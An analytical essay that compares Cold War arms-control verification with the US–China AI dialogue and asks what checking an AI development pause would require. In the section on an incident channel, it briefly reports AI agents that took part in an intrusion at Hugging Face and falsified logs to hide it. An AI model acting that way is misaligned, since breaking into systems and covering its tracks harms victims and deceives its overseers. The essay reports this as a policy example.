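In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that capped the number of missile launchers. Neither included on-site inspections. Each side relied on its own "national technical means", such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other side's monitoring or deliberately hide anything from it. This was a large concession by the Soviet Union, which had rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 offer to let each country photograph the other from the air within two weeks of receiving it.

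The agreements also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could raise suspicions, exchange information and agree on procedures. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records how it worked. Each country appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They had met for 15 sessions by September 1979, and the commissioners could send each other messages between sessions. Meetings were private, which the American commissioner thought made them more candid. The commission had no judge and could not impose penalties.

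It nevertheless dealt with a wide range of suspicions:

| Who raised it | Suspicion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New Soviet silos might hold extra missiles | Moscow said they were launch-control posts, and Washington eventually agreed |
| United States | An air-defence radar was tracking ballistic missiles, as a missile defence would | Moscow denied breaking the treaty, but the activity soon stopped |
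| United States | The new SS-19 missile was too big to count as "light" | The agreement had no definition of a heavy missile, so negotiators wrote one into the next treaty |
| United States | The Soviet Union was late in dismantling old launchers | Moscow admitted that 41 were unfinished and completed the work by an agreed date |
| Soviet Union | Shelters over American silos hid what was inside | Washington shrank the shelters by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
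| Soviet Union | The United States had not fully dismantled a missile-defence site in Montana | American officials showed photographs of the site before and after |

The shelters show why a channel is useful to a country that is keeping its promises. The United States said the shelters only protected construction work from the weather. Soviet satellites could not confirm this, but a complaint in the commission led to a change that made confirmation possible. An operator whose data centre looked suspicious could reassure a rival in a similar way.

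The dispute over the Soviet SS-19 missile shows why an arms control agreement needs precise definitions. On the last day of the 1972 negotiations, the American delegation announced its own definition of a heavy missile, which the Soviet delegation had already rejected. Because the two sides had not agreed on a definition, the Americans could complain about the SS-19 three years later but could not call it a violation. An AI agreement that did not define a training run precisely would invite a similar dispute over whether reinforcement learning counts as one.

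These results come mostly from an American government that wanted the Senate to approve another treaty. Critics read the record differently. A list of alleged violations in CIA files still includes the launch-control silos and Moscow's repeated falsification of its dismantling reports. The commission also depended on political support. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, while press reports of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder.

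The hardest dispute, over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, took six years to resolve. The United States detected the radar under construction in the early 1980s. The ABM Treaty allowed such early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, and this one was far inland. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019), Washington raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983. Moscow claimed the radar tracked objects in space. Three members of Congress visited it in 1987 and doubted this explanation. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it, largely because the dispute stood in the way of a new treaty he wanted.

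The United States could wait six years because the radar had little military value. In an AI pause, even a one-year dispute could exceed the time available to respond. The commission is therefore a good model for how officials can discuss suspicions, but they would need to work faster in an AI pause.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first US–Soviet treaty with intrusive inspections. The Soviet delegation had walked out of the talks in November 1983. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, however, the Soviet Union accepted on-site verification in principle, according to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). The treaty took effect in June 1988, and permanent inspectors arrived a month later.

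The two countries exchanged detailed data on their missiles and bases, and inspectors checked the data in 1988. Each side could then visit the listed sites at short notice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the quotas as 20 visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

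The inspections at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city with a missile assembly plant, are the closest parallel to inspecting an AI data centre. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. One difference was that the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25.

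Up to 30 American inspectors could stay at Votkinsk year-round. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. They weighed and measured any railway wagon large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, and used an imaging device to see the length and diameter of what was inside. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside. A Soviet team had matching rights outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

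Votkinsk therefore shows that inspectors can separate permitted work from banned work in the same building without learning how the product is made. Network taps at a data centre would apply the same idea, and re-running a random sample of a cluster's work would resemble opening eight missile canisters a year. But missiles are easier to contain than model weights, because a banned missile could leave Votkinsk only on a very large vehicle, while the weights of a banned model could leave a data centre on a few disks or through a cable.

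The treaty also created a Special Verification Commission for disputes, but the commission failed to resolve the most important one. In 2013, twelve years after inspections ended, American officials accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Podvig and Woolf note that the commission did not meet on the issue until late 2016. Washington did not name the missile until 2017, and it never gave Russia the evidence that the missile had flown too far. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

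The Soviet Union let visitors see the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the two sides had no agreed facts about the cruise missile, and much of the American case rested on intelligence. Negotiators had also designed the 1987 treaty's inspections for missiles that already existed, so the treaty offered no good way to measure a new one. AI changes much faster than cruise missiles, so an agreement that could not adapt its checks would have this problem within months.

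### A joint experiment and the last treaty

Rivals can also test their verification tools together before they rely on them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States held off ratifying the treaty, partly because officials disputed whether seismographs could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In September 1987 the two governments decided to try out their methods at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk the next month. This Joint Verification Experiment helped negotiators write new monitoring rules, and the treaty took effect in December 1990.

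Amodo names the experiment, along with Project Vela, as a model for work on AI verification. An AI version would be fairly simple. Each country could carry out a training run of known size in one of its own data centres while the other's engineers measured it with power meters and network taps. Both would learn how accurate the tools were, and neither would have to pause AI development first.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which satellites cannot do.

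The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to its numerical limits. The treaty's last three years therefore depended on that promise and on what each side could see from a distance. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing replaced it (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*).

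Disputes unrelated to verification did much of the damage to arms control between Washington and Moscow. The Berlin crisis helped end the test moratorium, the downing of an American spy plane in 1960 ruined a chance of a test ban, and the war in Ukraine finished off New START's inspections. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly damage an AI pause, even if its inspectors did their work well.

### Missiles and chips

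Inspectors can count AI chips as they counted missiles, though they would have to account for about 20 million chips, compared with fewer than 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty. The common objection to the nuclear analogy, that inspectors cannot count AI, applies only to AI's capabilities. So does Shaw and colleagues' argument that AI does not suit treaties that limit things states can define and monitor, because its main effects may come through the systems it changes.

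The INF Treaty banned whole classes of missile, so finding one was proof of a violation. An AI pause would leave most chips in ordinary use, so the presence of a chip would not prove a violation. The nuclear record therefore supports the use of registers and chip counts, but it offers little evidence on whether inspectors could tell training from inference.

### Private companies

The US and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but private companies build frontier AI. Shaw and colleagues point out that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. A government would have to make its own companies obey a pause before it could promise one to a rival.

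Soviet inspectors also monitored a private American company during the Cold War. Hercules owned the plant at Magna, where the inspectors had the right to stop and weigh large vehicles as they left. But Hercules made rocket motors for the government, which could easily insist that the company accept inspection. AI companies have many other customers and more secrets that a competitor could sell. The Magna precedent shows that an American company can operate with foreign inspectors at its gate, but not that one would give them access to its network.

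### Parity and a moving race

The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate some cheating on nuclear treaties because each had enough weapons to retaliate. Podvig and Woolf argue that many of the limits merely confirmed what both countries had already planned, so breaking them would have brought little military advantage. American negotiators aimed to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. An AI pause needs the same standard, but a smaller violation might matter if a lead in AI can be decisive.

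The two countries may not have to be equal before they can agree. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, observes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up with the United States. He thinks China has the opposite incentive, since a country that is behind and fears an American attack should want an agreement now. The 1963 test ban supports his view more than he acknowledges, because the Soviet Union signed it while the United States had several times as many warheads. But that treaty let both countries keep improving their weapons through underground tests. A full pause would require a much larger concession from China, because it would keep China in second place.

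### Decades or months

Favaro and Clark's point that arms control took decades is true of the politics. Once both governments were willing, or one had decided to go ahead by itself, the practical work was much quicker:

| Arrangement | Starting point | In operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | August 1963 | 10 months |
| Vela satellites | ARPA takes on the project, December 1959 | October 1963 | 3 years 10 months |
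| Standing Consultative Commission | American proposal, late 1969 | December 1972 | 3 years |
| Permanent INF inspectors | Soviet acceptance in principle, October 1986 | July 1988 | 21 months |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Decision to hold one, September 1987 | August 1988 | 11 months |
| New START inspections | Start of talks, spring 2009 | April 2011 | 2 years |

Even the fastest inspection system took 21 months, slightly longer than the 19 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The INF inspectors relied mainly on scales, measuring equipment and X-rays that engineers already understood, an advantage AI inspectors would lack.

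Podvig and Woolf add that better relations made the INF Treaty and its successor possible, not the other way round. If that holds for AI, building verification tools will not persuade Washington or Beijing to pause, but it could determine how soon a pause could begin once they decided to. Each country can develop its own tools before any agreement, as ARPA did with Vela. A joint trial like the one in 1988 would need the other government's consent, but only to a single experiment, not to a treaty.

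## What the United States and China have agreed and checked between them

The United States and China have no treaty like the INF Treaty. Their agreements cover narrower matters, such as encounters at sea, commercial hacking, company audits and, since 2024, AI. Most consist only of promises or hotlines. The best examples of Americans checking compliance inside China come from commerce, where the United States could withhold something Chinese companies wanted.

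### Telephones that nobody answered

The two governments opened a hotline between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said the bombing was a mistake, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week.

Also in 1998, the two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet every year to discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid accidents. It sets no rules for how ships and aircraft should act when they meet, and it provides for no inspections. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. Officers held a special meeting under the agreement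 in September, five months after the collision.

The defence ministries added a telephone hotline in 2008. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that when Americans had tried it, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. The Chinese ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

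The equipment worked on these occasions, so the failures were political. American officials most want a line when relations are at their worst, but Beijing tends to withhold contact in protest. It had already cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A channel for an AI pause would have to work despite this habit. There was no penalty for silence in 2023, but there would be if a query left unanswered after a fixed time counted as a violation.

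### A pledge on hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also set up a ministerial dialogue, to be held twice a year, and a hotline for cases that stalled. The AI agreement of 2026 looks much like this package but does not include a prohibition.

China seems to have kept this promise for a while at most. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the pledge. Its rival FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen steeply by mid-2016, but that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and shortly after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security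 Agency, said that China was well outside the agreement. A month later, prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a years-long campaign.

Xi made the promise a few weeks after American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions. The United States never imposed the sanctions or replaced them with a penalty for breaking the promise.

Victims and their security firms could partly check this agreement by studying the intrusions, although nobody carried out inspections under it. Their findings were less useful because the pledge covered only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage and still allowed ordinary espionage. An investigator who had traced stolen files to Chinese state hackers still had to show why the hackers wanted them. An AI agreement that banned training intended to gain a strategic lead would have the same weakness, which a ban on training runs above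 a fixed size would avoid.

### Inspectors in Hong Kong

A 2022 agreement on company audits involved actual inspections. A 2002 American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities refused to allow these inspections because audit papers might contain state secrets. In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would bar a company's shares from American markets after three years without inspections. About 200 Chinese companies risked losing their listings.

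In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side, see complete, unredacted audit papers, and question staff. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They looked at eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. That month Congress also cut the time allowed for future refusals from three years to two.

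AI inspectors could adopt several of these arrangements. The Americans chose the sample, so the firms could not steer them towards cases without problems. The American inspectors could read some details, such as personal data, without taking copies. Chinese officials handed over the documents and took part in the interviews, so Beijing could present the inspections as cooperation between regulators.

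However, the companies with the most to hide may have avoided inspection. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A laboratory doing military work might also prefer to drop out of an inspection scheme, but a pause agreement could not allow that.

The US Commerce Department used similar pressure to get its export inspections done. Under a 2004 understanding with China's commerce ministry, its officials can visit Chinese firms to confirm that controlled American goods are where they should be, which is close to what a chip inspector would do. By 2022, Chinese scheduling delays had stalled many of these visits. That October, the department announced that it would restrict exports to any firm it could not check within 60 days, and could impose harsher restrictions after another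 60. By mid-December it had completed enough visits to take about two dozen Chinese organisations off its list of unverified firms.

In both cases, refusing the checks past a deadline would bring a penalty, while a Chinese company that accepted them could keep or recover something valuable. The United States could also impose the penalty with little harm to itself. A pause would be different because the usual penalty for cheating is a renewed race, which would hurt both countries. Neither arrangement gave Chinese officials matching access in the United States. The two cases show that China will sometimes admit American inspectors, but they provide no evidence that the United States would admit Chinese inspectors to an AI company.

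### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Xi and Biden agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. The two governments held only one round under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no joint statement, project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on chips.

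The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one, with technical agencies in support. Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted specialised talks on security, while Beijing mainly wanted to steady the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks. If that is right, the American delegation was better placed than the Chinese one to discuss verification.

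In November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this result. It is the clearest limit on AI that the two countries have stated jointly. Neither can check whether the other complies, because an outsider cannot see what software advises a nuclear commander. Both may well comply anyway, since neither has much to gain from letting a machine launch its missiles. Both have far more to gain from better AI, so the statement is weak evidence that they would keep a promise to pause.

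Official talks then stopped for two years. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and four days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. His statement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opened with a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". When Guo spoke, the White House had not formally announced the AI dialogue.

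Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the narrower purpose of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks.

### The Washington agreement

Trade negotiators from the two countries held the first session on AI when they met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, just before Xi's state visit. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would also lead the AI dialogue, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Some reports, including Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, treat the round planned for November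 as the first. But both governments called it the "next" meeting, which supports the ministry's version that the first was in September.

The summit's AI commitments are two sentences long. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the Chinese version, in which the two countries would establish a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, the White House's text has the same two elements but calls the arrangement the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to call the technology artificial intelligence.

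The matching texts are a modest achievement, given that the dispute over heavy Soviet missiles arose from a definition that only the Americans had accepted. But they were easy to match because they contain so little. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other.

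Bessent and He, the trade negotiators responsible for AI, have direct access to their presidents and can bargain over chips and AI together. But neither runs an agency that tests AI models or searches for hidden data centres, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt their work on AI. In September the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

### What the channel could carry

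A recent accident suggests how an incident channel might work. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers instead. OpenAI would have had to notice and tell the American government. Officials there would then have had to decide that it was serious enough to report and find someone in Beijing who could act on the warning. Like Hugging Face, the hospital might have discovered the attack before OpenAI or anyone in Washington did.

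Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and employ technical staff to run the system. China has no comprehensive AI law. In the United States, a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The law does not set up a channel for sharing those reports with China.

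Specialists differ on what the threshold should be. Triolo thinks an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, would separate accidents from deliberate attacks and quickly refer anything affecting nuclear command systems to the two leaders.

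The most detailed agenda came from *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account of China's state broadcaster, which drew on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Under this agenda, the two governments would first define a major risk and a severe loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if either government failed to report one.

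A penalty for not reporting incidents would be the first compliance rule on AI between the two countries. They could enforce it only in part. A government whose networks were attacked could complain that it had not been warned, but it could not learn of an incident that stayed inside the other country's laboratory unless somebody leaked it.

Even if the negotiators settled all of these points, the channel would lack almost everything that a pause requires:

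| | Agreed in September 2026 | Needed to verify a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on development | None | A rule specific enough to check, such as a maximum size for training runs |
| Declarations | None | Registers of data centres and chips |
| Exchange of information | Warnings about incidents, still undefined | Answers to formal queries by a deadline |
| Access | None | Inspections, or equipment that both sides trust |
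| Disputes | General talks led by Bessent and He | A procedure that ends within the response window |
| Consequences | None | An agreed response, such as a right to resume training |

Nothing in the existing dialogue's two sentences prevents the two governments from adding the missing elements, but these are the difficult ones. The element in the first row has to come before the others, because inspectors cannot verify compliance with a limit that does not exist.

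### The November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries were still establishing the warning channel more than six weeks after they announced it.

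Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but according to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares Bessent's words with the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which refers to keeping AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems.

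The understanding also doesn't define human involvement, so a commander could meet it either by approving a whole operation once or by confirming every strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, supports clear limits but told VOA that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, it would be hard to write a rule that inspectors could apply.

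It is doubtful whether the formal talks took place on time. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (undated), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two sides had confirmed them for 27 November and had held several preparatory exchanges on the agenda and participants. In early December, however, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. If officials did meet on 27 November, there was still no public sign of a result by early December.

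The incident channel was apparently not yet working ten weeks after the summit, even though it is the easiest part of the agreement, since it restricts nobody. The US–Soviet hotline took ten months to set up. A delay of a few weeks would mean little by itself, but in a pause the two governments would have to establish something much more demanding while the time left to respond was already shrinking.

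### Where the two governments stand on slowing down

Neither government has endorsed a pause. In mid-September Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reported that on 29 September, four days after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products.

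In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After returning to Washington, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because superintelligence might be "too super", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. The announcement was a change of tone, since he had resisted guardrails in May and September. However, a pause would conflict with some of his other statements in a way that guardrails such as safety tests would not.

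Chinese leaders talk much more about control. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to develop AI well and keep it in check, and *Qiushi* published its warning about AI escaping human control two months later. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay seems inconsistent with these statements at first. Asked about the essay, Guo condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A Global Times editorial called the essay a Cold War playbook.

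Amodei had called for both a slowdown and keeping advanced chips from China so that the United States would stay ahead. The Chinese replies were aimed mostly at the second proposal, so they are poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits on both countries. Nobody in the American government has made such an offer.

Chinese officials may also mean something different by "losing control". The day after Amodei's essay was published, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published one warning of powerful AI in the hands of "hostile forces". He worried about foreign models that can find weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure, and about threats to the country's political and ideological security. A government with those fears would want limits on American AI, but it would also want stronger AI of its own.

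Some of the bluntest Chinese comments on a slowdown came from scientists at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee for AI. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace. The speakers advise the government but do not speak for it, although a Free Press Journal headline calls them leaders.

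Gao would, however, restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. These are close to the systems that advocates of a pause fear most, so a narrow ban on them might be the easiest limit for both sides to discuss. But such a ban would be much harder to check than a limit on training runs, because chip counts and power meter readings cannot show whether a model can change its goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that the companies themselves may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

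Li Yan, who heads research on technology and cybersecurity at a Chinese state think tank, goes further than the scientists in *習近平訪美*, a commentary for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Li describes AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which calls to slow down grow while everyone speeds up, because no side will pause alone. Li adds that the two countries would set an important example if they found a way to control the pace of development together. This is still a scholar's opinion, but it shows that a state researcher can raise joint pacing in public.

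### Chips as an obstacle and as leverage

American export controls have come up at nearly every stage of these talks. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech sales to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, describing Beijing's difficulty to KPBS, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while denying it frontier compute.

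The United States tightened its rules on rented chips in the autumn. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

Supporters of the controls can answer that talks become easier when China has less hope of winning. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations observed that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. A larger American lead might weaken that belief, or it might equally convince Chinese officials that American talk of safety is a pretext. The record so far is no help in distinguishing the two effects, because Washington has never relaxed the controls in exchange for anything on safety.

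The audit agreement suggests how US pressure could lead China to accept verification. The threat of delisting worked because a Chinese company could remove it by accepting inspections. The chip export controls give China no reason to declare its data centres, because declaring them would not get it better chips.

A conditional offer would also make cheating less attractive. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country scored 6 for a joint pause, 10 for cheating undetected and 2 for cheating and being caught, so detection had to be at least 50 percent likely. If access to American chips is worth another 2 for as long as China appears to comply, complying scores 8 and undetected cheating scores 12, while cheating that is caught still scores 2 because China loses the chips. The chance of detection then has to be at least (12 − 8)/(12 − 2), or 40 percent.

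Rewarding China with chips would also speed up a breakout from the pause. Rented computing in data centres outside China would be a safer reward, because the United States could have it switched off after a violation. Trump has ruled out letting American companies build data centres abroad, which would leave less to rent. Chinese demand for American chips is also uncertain. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own supply. If Chinese chips improve, the reward will be worth less each year.

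### What the dialogue should do next

Most specialists who have commented want the dialogue to stay modest. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with talks on how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

Chinese scholars have made more specific suggestions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. According to AI Safety in China, she proposes technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, agreed terminology, and communication about incidents. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 nuclear statement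 by bringing in powers such as Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed red lines. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would fit Bessent's plan to compare testing methods. But tests before release would not reveal a breach of a pause, because a government that secretly trained a forbidden model would not submit it for testing.

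IFP's proposal to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures is more ambitious, and Beijing might see it as an attempt to inspect China under American rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone. She also wants the two sides to exchange incident reports and model evaluation methods on a reciprocal basis. She therefore objects mainly to the United States writing the rules alone, and a jointly drafted proposal could meet that objection.

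Waiting could also delay a pause, because monitoring tools and inspection arrangements could each take a year or two to prepare. If the dialogue spends its first years on general risks, the governments will still have to prepare both when a crisis makes them want a pause.

Some of the modest proposals could shorten that wait if officials designed them with verification in mind. An exercise simulating an AI accident could include a simulated power surge at a data centre. American officials would send a formal question, Chinese officials would get an answer from a real operator, and then the two sides would swap roles. Both would learn how many days a reply takes, who has the authority to give it, and which details companies refuse to release. The exercise would not expose model weights or commit either government to a pause.

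Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first, build trust and let the federal government follow. California is home to several of the leading laboratories and already collects reports of safety incidents, so it would be useful for its officials to compare definitions with their Chinese counterparts. But they could not offer chips, admit foreign inspectors to the country or promise that the United States would stop.
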